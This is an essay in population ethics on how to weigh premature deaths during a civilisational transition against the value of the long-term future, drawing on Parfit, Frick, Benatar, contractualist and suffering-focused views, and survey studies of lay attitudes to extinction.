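# Weighing deaths during a transition against the value of the long-term future

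## What is being weighed against what?

Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree over how to weigh deaths on the way to an outcome against the value of what comes afterwards. Discussions usually start with a thought experiment from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the second outcome is worse than the first and the third is worse than the second. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent everything their descendants might have done on a planet that should stay habitable for another billion years. The Prindle Institute (2022),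 an American ethics centre, still uses the comparison when it discusses nuclear war.

Counting only deaths cannot lead to Parfit's answer. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills 80 million more, so the first step, from peace to the 99% war, adds 99 times as many deaths as the second. Anyone who agrees with Parfit must be counting something besides deaths, and philosophers dispute whether they should. The issue extends well beyond nuclear war. Humanity might reach the same good future gradually, with few deaths, or after a collapse that kills billions, and it might also lose its future without anyone dying early.

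### Deaths on the way and value afterwards

A *transition* is the period between the present and some later, lasting state of civilisation. It could last a few years, or centuries if survivors have to rebuild from very little. *Transition deaths* are the premature deaths that would not have happened without the transition.

The last part of that definition matters because a raw total of deaths would mislead. As Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Suppose that 60 million people die each year of ordinary causes. Over a twenty-year transition, that makes 1.2 billion deaths without any catastrophe, so if the actual total is 1.25 billion, only 50 million of them are transition deaths. The word "premature" matters too, since practically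 everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years whichever path the world takes, and a path can only bring those deaths forward.

A sensible count of transition deaths has to compare the transition path with a world where the cause of those deaths is absent altogether, such as one where the war never starts. Comparing it with the nearest alternative, which changes as little as possible, gives absurd results. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young person steps absent-mindedly off the kerb and a bus kills her. In the nearest alternative, perhaps the bus still hits her and she dies of her injuries a few weeks later, which would mean she lost only those weeks. To measure her loss sensibly, we have to imagine that the bus never came. The nearest alternative would also make every extinction trivial, because the same cause would still wipe everyone out slightly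 later.

Even then, the choice of baseline can change the number of transition deaths counted. A path on which medicine stagnates for fifty years may involve none when compared with today's death rates, but it involves a great many when compared with a world where medicine keeps improving.

*D* is the badness of the deaths during the transition. It need not be proportional to the number of deaths, because a child who would have lived another seventy years plausibly loses more than someone with a year left. *F* is long-term value, the value of everything that happens after the transition, and it covers whoever matters morally at that point. Mogensen includes every being with moral status, including animals. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological.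 So *F* does not automatically drop to zero if *Homo sapiens* goes extinct.

F can be measured on a scale like the one in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. That scale sets extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. The best feasible future is roughly the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A future in between has value p if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 instead, a future with F = 10 is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

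The method only works for moral views on which any two prospects can be compared and the comparisons are consistent with each other, and MacAskill accepts that some views do not meet these conditions. His scale also applies to whole futures, whereas F leaves out the transition. F can fall below 0, because a future dominated by suffering could be worse than extinction.

### Longtermism and two views about population

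*Longtermism* is, roughly, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty, which look ahead a few decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists have thousands or even millions of years in mind. Greaves and MacAskill defend *strong longtermism*, the stronger thesis that the most important thing about our actions is their impact on the far future. (They take the far future to start about a hundred years from now, though a transition may end earlier or later.) They claim only that the good we can do for the far future is many times larger than the good we can do in the near future, not that the near-term good is small.

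Nobody knows how a transition will turn out, so people usually argue in terms of *expected value*, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If survivors of a collapse have an even chance of rebuilding a civilisation with F = 100, and otherwise die out with F = 0, then expected F is 50. This figure lets us compare risky prospects with each other and with safe ones, even though F is not 50 in either outcome.

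How much the future is worth depends heavily on how we count people who might never exist. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. An extra happy life adds to that total no matter who lives it or when, so a long and populous future can be worth an enormous amount, and all of that value would be lost if humanity went extinct.

On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is how life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway. Creating extra happy people does not in itself make things better. Greaves and MacAskill explain that, in the spirit of this approach, extinction is in itself at worst neutral, because no one is worse off for never having been born. A person-affecting theorist can still count the deaths in a nuclear war in full, since the victims exist, but leaves out the part of F that consists in additional people existing.

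### Five cases

In the invented cases below, deaths and long-term value vary separately. Each case begins with 8 billion people, and F runs from 0 to 100.

| Case | Transition deaths | F |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition | 1 million | 100 |
| Collapse with recovery | 7 billion | 100 if survivors rebuild civilisation, 0 if they do not |
| Peaceful loss | None | 10 |
| Violent extinction | 8 billion | 0 |
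| Childless extinction | None | 0 |

All the numbers are stipulations. They are not estimates of anything, and a real path would come with wide uncertainty about both columns.

The smooth transition kills one person in 8,000. In the collapse, seven people in eight die, and the billion survivors may or may not manage to rebuild.

Peaceful loss is perhaps the hardest to picture, because nothing in it need look like a disaster. Everyone lives out a normal life, but civilisation settles permanently into a state that realises a tenth of what it could have. The inhabitants might be quite content. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a future could lose most of its potential value without making the people in it unhappy, for instance because they have engineered their own preferences to suit mediocre circumstances. (Peaceful loss may still qualify as an *existential catastrophe*, a term for events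 that destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had.)

P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* depicts a childless extinction, in which the human race has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, writing for Oxford University Press, notes that this version of doomsday does not require anyone to die prematurely. All 8 billion people eventually die, as they would have anyway, so the number of transition deaths is zero. The table leaves out the despair of living in such a world because it is neither an early death nor something that happens after the transition.

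Someone who looks only at deaths would rank peaceful loss and childless extinction joint first, with no deaths, followed by the smooth transition, collapse with recovery, and violent extinction. Someone who looks only at F, and assumes that the survivors do rebuild, would rank the smooth transition and collapse with recovery joint first, then peaceful loss, then the two extinctions joint last. Between the two rankings, childless extinction moves from joint first to joint last, and collapse with recovery moves from next to last to joint first.

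Neither ranking is easy to accept. Ranking by deaths alone puts human extinction through infertility above a magnificent future reached after a million deaths. Ranking by F alone puts the smooth transition level with a recovered collapse, although the collapse killed 6.999 billion more people. It also puts violent extinction level with extinction through infertility.

The five cases make ten pairs, and the two measures conflict in only four of them. In the other six, one case is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, the smooth transition beats the collapse, and every other case beats violent extinction. The four conflicting pairs require weighing because the case with fewer deaths has the worse future. They compare either the smooth transition or the collapse with either peaceful loss or childless extinction.

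Weighing D against F requires a way to convert one into the other. Suppose D can be expressed in points on the same scale as F and subtracted, so that an outcome is worth F − D. Collapse with certain recovery is then better than peaceful loss if 7 billion deaths count for fewer than 90 points. If the chance of recovery is only 50%, the collapse has an expected F of 50 and is better only if the deaths count for fewer than 40 points. At a 10% chance, the expected F is 10, the same as in peaceful loss, so the collapse is worse if the deaths count for anything at all. Someone who holds the total view and expects an astronomically large future may think that 7 billion deaths count for a tiny fraction of a point. Others would put the figure far higher, or deny that deaths and the value of the future belong on one scale.

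### Which outcome is better, and what anyone may do about it

So far the question has been which outcome is better. Philosophers call a theory that answers it an *axiology*. What people ought to do, or may do, is a separate, *deontic* question. The two questions coincide only for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes.

The cases show why the question of which outcome is better should be kept separate from the question of what someone may do to bring it about. Imagine a ruler who could turn peaceful loss into the smooth transition by having a million people killed. One can consistently think that the smooth transition is much the better outcome and that the ruler must not order the killings. D and F are the same whether the million died in unpreventable accidents or by firing squad, but most people think the difference matters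 a great deal to what the ruler may do.

Writers on the long-term future generally make this reservation themselves. MacAskill says that his focus on good outcomes does not commit him to maximising the good by any means. Mogensen assumes that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what we ought to do, and allows that other things may too. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine, given that the French Revolution may have helped to bring about a more liberal and democratic world. They think it would not, because prohibitions as serious as the one on mass killing may be absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another route to a similar long-term good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

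Greaves and MacAskill do think that value settles what we ought to do in a more limited range of cases, such as choosing which charity to support. When a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, they think one ought to choose an option that is close to the best. Even this step is contested. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against a broader "Stakes Principle", on which high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant, so that one ought simply to do whatever is best. He also doubts that there is a sound argument that far-future effects settle what we ought to do because they matter most to the value of our options, at least for the ways of improving the future that Greaves and MacAskill focus on. But Greaves and MacAskill's own premise applies only where no serious constraint is in play,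 so accepting it does not commit anyone to the view that the ruler may kill a million people.

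## Is extinction bad for any reason beyond the deaths it involves?

Humanity would be gone whether everyone was killed or people stopped having children, but only the first would involve 8 billion early deaths. If extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people alive at the time, the second should trouble us much less, and perhaps not at all. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right reaction.

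Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, splits extinction into two parts. *Going Extinct* is the process by which humanity dies out, and *Being Extinct* is the state that follows, in which there are no people. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped us out, but for different reasons. One may be thinking only of the suffering and the billions of lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would then never be born. Their disagreement becomes clear when they consider a case like universal infertility, in which humanity dies out without any lives being cut short. The same distinction applies to our own deaths, since someone can dread dying but not mind the thought of being dead, or the reverse.

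### What the last death adds

If a catastrophe kills more and more of the world's 8 billion people, and each death adds the same amount of badness, the total badness rises steadily with the number of deaths. Three families of views can agree on this up to the last survivor, but they differ over how the total changes when that person dies.

On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. The last death adds as much harm as any other, and then the total stops growing because nobody is left to be harmed. Violent extinction is the worst catastrophe that could happen to the present population, because no other could kill as many people. Childless extinction would not be bad at all if everybody freely chose to have no children and lived out a contented life. If the infertility were involuntary, as in P. D. James's novel, the grief of people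 who wanted children and the gloom of the last generation would count against it, but only as suffering.

On a *further-loss view*, extinction is also bad because of what is lost when nobody is left. The last death therefore adds extra badness, and how much it adds depends on what one takes the loss to be. The loss is the same if humanity dies out because people stop having children, so someone who thinks it is enormous will find childless extinction almost as bad as violent extinction.

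On a *pro-extinctionist view*, it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. Most people who hold such a view agree that deaths in a catastrophe are terrible and that more deaths make it worse, but they think the resulting extinction would itself be an improvement. They think the best way for humanity to end would be for everyone to choose not to have children.

The badness of extinction can be divided into D, the badness of everyone dying early, and L, whatever extinction adds once nobody is left. Violent extinction has a badness of D + L. If humanity instead dies out because people stop having children, and the last generation is content, the badness is L alone. L is zero on an equivalence view, positive on a further-loss view and negative on a pro-extinctionist view.

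Parfit's comparison of the two wars turns out to require more than a positive L. The war that kills 99% has a badness of 0.99D, and going on to kill everyone adds 0.01D + L. The second figure is larger only if L is greater than 0.98D, so the further loss has to be about as bad as killing everyone alive. Somebody who put L at half of D would hold a further-loss view and still disagree with Parfit, because the step from peace to the 99% war would be nearly twice as large as the step from there to extinction. (All this assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they do not, part of L belongs to the first step.)

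### Who could complain of never being born?

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the classic argument for an equivalence view in the 1960s. He thought that utilitarians should want people to be happy, but that this gives them no reason to create more people to increase happiness. On this person-affecting reasoning, nobody would be worse off if everyone voluntarily stopped having children, and Narveson concluded that we have no obligation to keep the species going.

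Contractualists reach a similar conclusion from a different theory. For the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only because of what it means for individuals, not because it would make the universe worse. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argued that people who are never created bear no burden, so nobody is in a position to reject a principle that lets us not create them. In her view, causing extinction can still be wrong because of what it does to people who already exist, such as killing them early, but it would not be wrong if it did nothing to them against their will.

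Her conclusion is about whether an act is wrong, whereas the three curves are about how bad outcomes are. A contractualist could think the childless world is a worse outcome and still deny that bringing it about wrongs anyone.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns moves too quickly from the claim that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account to a claim about burdens, since people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that existing can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them than never existing, since they would have had no level of well-being otherwise. He also proposed a "wide" person-affecting principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited people. On this principle,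 an empty world is in one way worse than a future full of good lives, because those lives would benefit the people who lived them and an empty world would benefit nobody.

A simpler reply treats never existing as equivalent to a life at level zero, so that the unborn are worse off for not existing. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this reply because it would rule out too much. Almost any principle affects who gets born, so somebody would always have grounds to reject it, and Finneron-Burns had already pointed out that ordinary daily activities would become wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek instead give the unborn a weaker claim, on which existing people's claims to be better off may take priority over anyone's claim to be brought into existence, even when the benefit of existing is huge. A contractualist who took this view would accept that extinction involves a further loss but could give that loss much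 less weight than Parfit did.

Finneron-Burns also argues that existence cannot itself be an interest, because it is a precondition for having interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we would wrong a child by creating it if its life would be nothing but misery. The wrong lies in the kind of life the child would lead, and they see no reason why a good life could not matter in the same way. This seems to me the weaker of their replies, because the miserable child will exist and can complain, whereas the happy child we decide not to create never will, and Finneron-Burns relies on that difference. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their paper would not force a determined contractualist to change sides. They claim only that contractualism itself does not settle the question.

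The philosopher Johann Frick also denies that we have reason to create people for the sake of their happy lives. In *On the survival of humanity* (2020), he defends the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse in itself. Part of the evidence is John Broome's example of officials assessing a road-safety scheme, who count the people it will save but ignore all their descendants, whose well-being would add up to far more. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that neutrality explains this, because officials also ignore descendants who would have terrible lives, and neutrality about good lives doesn't justify that. They think it is more likely that officials ignore descendants because nobody has any idea how those lives would go. When we do know something about future people, for instance that genetic screening would spare them a disability,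 we routinely count it.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will die out sooner or later, if only because the stars will eventually go out. In *On becoming extinct*, the British philosopher James Lenman (2002) argues that the timing does not matter from an impersonal standpoint, because some generation must be the last and postponing the end only passes its misfortune to different people. He does accept personal reasons for wanting successors. People like the thought that someone will remember them and carry on their work, much as they like the thought of having children, and he regards this as a perfectly good part of an ethical life.

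Handfield, in *A good exit*, accepts much of this but notices an asymmetry. Suppose humanity could end now or a century from now. Postponing the end is good for people alive today, because others will take up their projects, and it is not bad for the eventual last generation, who would otherwise never have existed. The same holds at any later date, so delay is always better for someone and worse for no one. But this argument supports delay even if later generations will suffer badly, since they too would otherwise never have existed. Handfield therefore thinks we need to ask separately how good or bad those extra lives would be.

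Handfield also argues that we have strong reason to spare the last people the famine, war and disease they might live through, but that this is not a reason to make the species last longer. We would have just as much reason to prevent the famine if plenty of people were going to survive it, and making the end peaceful would satisfy that reason completely.

Someone who holds the total view has a different answer to Lenman. Every possible history has a last generation, but some histories have many more happy generations before it. Frick considers an awkward consequence of this answer, which is that many trillions of happy people living at the same time and then dying out would be just as good as the same number spread over millions of years. Yet people who hope humanity will survive do not usually hope for as many people as possible to be alive at once. A defender of the total view can accept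 the consequence and say it seems strange because it is hard to imagine a planet on which trillions of people live well. Anyone who finds that unconvincing has to explain the value of survival by something besides the number of lives.

### What else might be lost?

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave an early, blunt statement of the further-loss view. He saw nothing obviously wrong with an individual choosing celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In his example everyone is willing and nobody dies early, so the crime consists entirely of L, which for a utilitarian is the happiness of all the people who would have lived.

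Owen Clifton raises a problem for measuring the loss from extinction by the net sum of happiness. Failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if we lose a utopia, but not if we lose only a dystopia. Yet a dystopia can contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia, for instance if it is much larger, so this measure can count its loss as worse. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity could better explain why extinction is bad.

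Parfit knew that many people care little about the mere sum of happiness. He thought they could still agree with him about the two wars if they valued what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods" of science, art and progress towards a just world. In the same passage, which Finneron-Burns quotes in *'Humanity'*, he says that the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. *Unfinished Business* develops a related idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that it would be unfortunate for humanity to die out soon because we would leave important business undone. On this account, extinction could be a serious loss even if the future would not contain much welfare.

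The American writer Jonathan Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), called human extinction a "second death". A nuclear war that left no survivors would kill every living person and also prevent the birth of everyone who might have come later. The philosopher Günther Anders had earlier used the same phrase for something that would happen to the dead. He thought that with nobody left to remember them, it would be as if they had never lived. One can doubt this, because a life can have gone well even if nobody remembers it. An equivalence theorist will also say that the dead cannot be harmed in any case.

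Samuel Scheffler makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. If there are no more people, there will be no more singing, friendship or jokes, and someone who values these things has reason to be sorry about that even if nobody is left to miss them. The second is that much of what people do now would lose its point for them if they learned that no one would come after them.

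An equivalence theorist could apparently accept the second thought and count the despair as suffering. Handfield suggests a reading on which that is not enough. If our projects need an actual future, and not just our belief in one, then a generation that was the last without knowing it would lose the same thing while feeling cheerful. Handfield considers this the strongest kind of reason we have for prolonging the species. The loss harms people who exist, but it is neither suffering nor an early death.

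Frick thinks extinction would be a loss because humanity itself has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He bases this on humanity's unusual capacities, including language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make art and science. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which need not involve wanting more of it. We can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to survive without wanting a second one. Similarly, Frick believes we have reason to keep humanity going without having any reason to make it as numerous as possible. He adds that the reason is to keep humanity flourishing, so it would give us little cause to prolong a wretched existence.

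Finneron-Burns offers the comparison with the Sphinx but thinks it is the wrong one. The Sphinx can last for thousands of years as it is, but people die, so humanity can continue only if new people are created. If final value belongs to individual humans, respecting it does not require us to create more of them, and we may let the species die out, which Frick has told her he does not mean to allow. If it belongs to humanity as something over and above individuals, he needs to explain what that something is and how it could last without our creating more people. She proposes that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. I think this comparison helps Frick more than it hurts him, because someone can want a forest to last, and plant trees for that purpose, without believing that every additional tree makes the world better.

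A harder problem for Frick is that there is no obvious way to weigh humanity's final value against deaths. On the total view, D and L are both made up of well-being, so they at least share a unit. But we could know that humanity deserves protection for its own sake without knowing whether losing it would be as bad as a million early deaths, or 8 billion, or more.

These accounts also imply that the sharp increase in badness may come before the last person dies. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason but leaves them alive, and a catastrophe whose few survivors can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. If science, art or our capacity for moral thought is what matters, most of the loss has already happened in both cases, even though humans still exist.

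### Could extinction be an improvement?

David Benatar defends the best-known pro-extinctionist view in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no drawback. Benatar accepts that on this reasoning a life of bliss spoiled by a single pinprick is worse than no life at all, which most of his critics regard as a reason to reject his asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Other pro-extinctionists appeal instead to how much people suffer, or to the damage humans do to other species.

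Benatar distinguishes *killing-extinction*, in which something ends people's lives early, from *dying-extinction*, in which people stop having children and die when they would have died anyway. Dying-extinction corresponds to the childless case, and it is the only kind he finds morally acceptable. He still worries about the last generation, who would grow old in a society with nobody to run it, and he thinks creating some new people might be justified to make the decline easier. So even someone who puts a negative value on humanity's future can care a great deal about what happens on the way to extinction.

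It is less clear that a comparison of outcomes could explain Benatar's ban on killing. L is negative on his view. If it is larger in magnitude than D, then D + L is below zero, and even violent extinction leaves things better on balance. To oppose violent extinction, a pro-extinctionist has to show that the deaths outweigh all the suffering they would prevent, or appeal to a prohibition on killing that does not depend on the totals.

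There is also some confusion about what pro-extinctionists are committed to. When Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to take a survey, a commenter complained about the statement that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. The statement could mean that such a world would have positive value, or only that it would be better than a world with humans. Someone who believes life contains more bad than good can accept the second reading and still think an empty world has no value.

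### What people say when asked

The psychology researcher Stefan Schubert wrote in a 2019 Practical Ethics blog post, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that philosophers had often discussed Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him, but nobody had tested it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in a paper of the same title with 1,251 British adults, then repeated the experiment with 855 American adults and, in a shorter form, with 196 Oxford students.

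Schubert and colleagues gave participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover, and left out nuclear war because they saw no need to specify the cause. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

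The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile but killed no one. A third kept the deaths but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The "utopia" version described that future as very long and better than today in every conceivable way, with no wars, crime or depression, and stated that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe and reach it. A separate group of 71 people, who all named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, saw only the original and utopia versions.

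| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.*

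Parfit's prediction held up well, as fewer than a quarter of the adults in either country agreed with him without further prompting. But the rest are not necessarily equivalence theorists. With the 80% figure, the first step has a badness of 0.8D and the second 0.2D + L, so the second is worse only if L exceeds 0.6D. A participant could think that losing humanity's future is as bad as 4 billion deaths and still consistently give the majority answer.

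Doubts about recovery would push people toward the same answer. The original version did not mention recovery, and if civilisation might never recover from losing 80% of its people, the first step accounts for part of the expected loss of the future. If a participant thought recovery had a 50% chance, each step would account for half of that loss, and the first step would be greater because it involves more deaths, however large the loss was.

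The sterilisation version comes closest to childless extinction. Schubert and colleagues expected that participants would pay less attention to the immediate harm if nobody died, and would therefore be more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The share who did rose from 23% to 47% in Britain and from 19% to 29% in the United States, though the American difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). I take this as decent evidence that sympathy for the dead explains part of the original result, but clearly not all of it. Even with no deaths, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the first step was greater.

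This may be partly because sterilising billions of people against their will is itself a grave harm, and the first step sterilises four times as many people as the second. An equivalence theorist would expect this answer. A cleaner test would describe people who were content not to have children, which would remove the suffering as well as the deaths.

Describing the future as a utopia made the most difference. In that version, two thirds of the American adults and just over three quarters of the British ones found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues compare this with the reminder version and conclude that people care how good the future would be, as well as being influenced by whether they think about it. This is plausible, especially since their earlier survey of 183 Americans had found that those with higher hopes for the future thought extinction worse. But the utopia version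 also guaranteed recovery, whereas the reminder mentioned it only as a possibility, which may explain some of the increase.

Participants who gave some other ranking, 17% in the original British version and about a third of the Oxford students, never reached the question about differences. They would include anyone who thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on, so we can learn very little about pro-extinctionist opinion from the percentages.

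Schubert and colleagues suspect that the unprompted answers do not reflect people's considered views, because participants neglected the long-term consequences. In both adult samples, people who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit. This is suggestive, but the prompts all encouraged agreement with Parfit. None asked participants to dwell on what 6.4 billion deaths would be like for the victims, and doing so might have made them less likely to agree. The existential-risk group's answers do not help much either, since its members may have taken up the cause because they found extinction uniquely bad, or may have learned to see it that way from others who work on it.

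We can't learn from survey answers whether L is zero or enormous, but we can use them to check arguments that assume everyone finds a particular view obvious. Most people don't find Parfit's ranking obvious, or the opposite ranking either, since most abandon that one when told that the future would be good enough.

Both repetitions came from the original team. Lucius Caviola, one of its members, also worked on later surveys that asked about extinction more generally and did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said good. When one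 of the American samples ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People could rank it low even if they thought extinction would be a great loss, because they might also consider it unlikely or doubt that efforts to prevent it would achieve much.

The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern more than the deaths themselves. Participants also judged painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average they still thought painless extinction was bad. Coleman and colleagues report, however, that most participants had been picturing a catastrophe that killed everyone alive. An equivalence theorist can agree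 that such a catastrophe would be terrible even if it were painless, because it would still cut 8 billion lives short.

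## Does suffering on the way count differently from death?

Anyone who thinks painless extinction would be terrible for the people killed must believe that death is bad even when it is painless. In most catastrophes, people suffer as they die and lose the years they would otherwise have had, while the survivors go hungry, grieve and live in disorder. A death toll gives some idea of the lost years but very little of the suffering, which could differ enormously between two collapses that each killed 7 billion people.

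From here on, D covers only the loss of life itself. S is the badness of all the suffering during the transition, including the pain of dying and the survivors' suffering. For someone willing to put all three on one scale, an outcome is worth F − D − S.

### Painless annihilation

At a philosophy colloquium in Salzburg in 1968, Hermann Vetter said that the real evil of a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the terrible suffering beforehand. He would not consider it an evil if humanity vanished "in a millionth of a second without any suffering imposed on anybody". The philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes the remark in *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction* (2022).

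In Vetter's case S is zero, because nobody feels anything and nobody is left to grieve. If we set aside the further loss of humanity's future, only D remains, so the question is whether death harms the person who dies.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought death does not harm the person who dies, because while we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. An Epicurean who also holds an equivalence view should agree with Vetter.

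Most philosophers who reject this conclusion accept some version of the *deprivation account*, on which death is bad for us to the extent that it deprives us of good life we would otherwise have had. If a woman dies at 30 but would otherwise have lived happily to 80, her actual life is worse for her than the longer one by fifty good years. Epicureans ask when she suffers this harm, since she no longer exists during the missing years. A deprivation theorist can answer that one whole life can be worse for her than another without the harm occurring at any particular time. Epicureans also have to accept that painlessly killing a happy person in her sleep does not harm her. They can still call the killing wrong, perhaps because she did not consent to it, but many people think this leaves out the main reason it is wrong, which is the harm to her.

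If annihilation deprives 8 billion people of forty years each, 320 billion years of life are lost. On the deprivation account, how bad this is depends on what those years would have been like. Roger Crisp, in *Pessimism about the Future* (2022), imagines an asteroid that instantly destroys all sentient life, and points out that it would make some lives less good overall and others less bad. For example, someone whose future held only agony would be better off if the asteroid hit.

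The dispute with Epicurus matters less on the total view, because losing 320 billion mostly happy years lowers the sum of well-being whether or not death harms anyone. But on this view those years are also replaceable, since equally good years in other people's lives would restore the sum.

Suppose instead that only seven people in eight vanish, just as painlessly. There are a billion fewer deaths, but S is no longer zero. The survivors have lost most of the people they love, and there may be nobody to run the hospitals or bring in the harvest. Someone who counted only suffering would have to wish that the last billion had vanished too. A deprivation theorist can object that their deaths would take away another 40 billion years of life. An ordinary collapse is worse than either case, because the victims also suffer as they die.

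The survivors' suffering can last much longer than the catastrophe. If a billion people remain, with a life expectancy of 40 and a stable population, about 25 million children are born each year. After 280 years, 7 billion people have been born, as many as died in the collapse. If their lives are hard, S could be very large, and an estimate based on the original death toll would leave out most of it.

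People facing extinction might suffer in other ways. Rubén Mantella, in *La dictadura del futuro*, distinguishes between the concrete physical and psychological harm to the last generation and the distress of those who foresee the end and feel their efforts have lost their meaning. Torres considers catastrophes that cause extinction different in kind from those with survivors. Judged by suffering alone, either kind could be worse. Survivors who expect to rebuild are spared the despair of being the last, but they and their descendants may face centuries of hardship.

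### How much priority should suffering have?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering, especially severe suffering (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024, *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*). Strong *negative utilitarians* count only suffering and want as little of it in total as possible. People who give extreme suffering *lexical priority* may value happiness, but think no amount of it can outweigh the worst suffering. On weaker views, happiness can outweigh suffering, but a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness.

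An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the comparison between collapse with recovery and peaceful loss. Suppose the collapse involves 20 units of suffering on the way, and the rebuilt world then contains 130 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. Peaceful loss contains 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, F is 100 after the recovery and 10 in the peaceful loss, as in the original cases. The example leaves out D for now.

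| Weight on suffering | Collapse with recovery | Peaceful loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as happiness | 80 | 10 |
| Twice happiness | 30 | 8 |
| Three times happiness | −20 | 6 |
| Only suffering counts | −50 | −2 |

The ranking changes when suffering counts for about two and a half times as much as happiness. At a weight of three, the suffering during the collapse decides the ranking, because the rebuilt world would score 40 without it. A negative utilitarian would prefer peaceful loss even if a smooth transition led to the same future, because that future contains 30 units of suffering and peaceful loss only two.

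A negative utilitarian could also consider collapse with recovery worse than violent extinction, because the survivors and their descendants would suffer and their happiness wouldn't count in recovery's favor. Even someone who values happiness may doubt that rebuilding makes up for a collapse. Knutsson (2023), in *My moral view*, endorses the philosopher Clark Wolf's principle that the proper response to misery is to help the miserable, not to create happy people as a counterbalance. The happiness of people born three centuries after a collapse doesn't help those who starved in it. Knutsson also counts violence and ruined lives as bad in themselves, which makes a collapse worse than its pain alone would.

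But a negative utilitarian would not always prefer the peaceful loss. A future with F = 10 might contain 100 units of happiness and 90 of suffering, for instance if its contented human inhabitants kept vast numbers of animals in misery. A negative utilitarian would then prefer the collapse. The rebuilt civilisation might also abolish suffering, which Parfit thought our descendants might manage. Total suffering would then stop at the 20 units from the collapse, while even a mild peaceful loss could exceed that if it went on for long enough.

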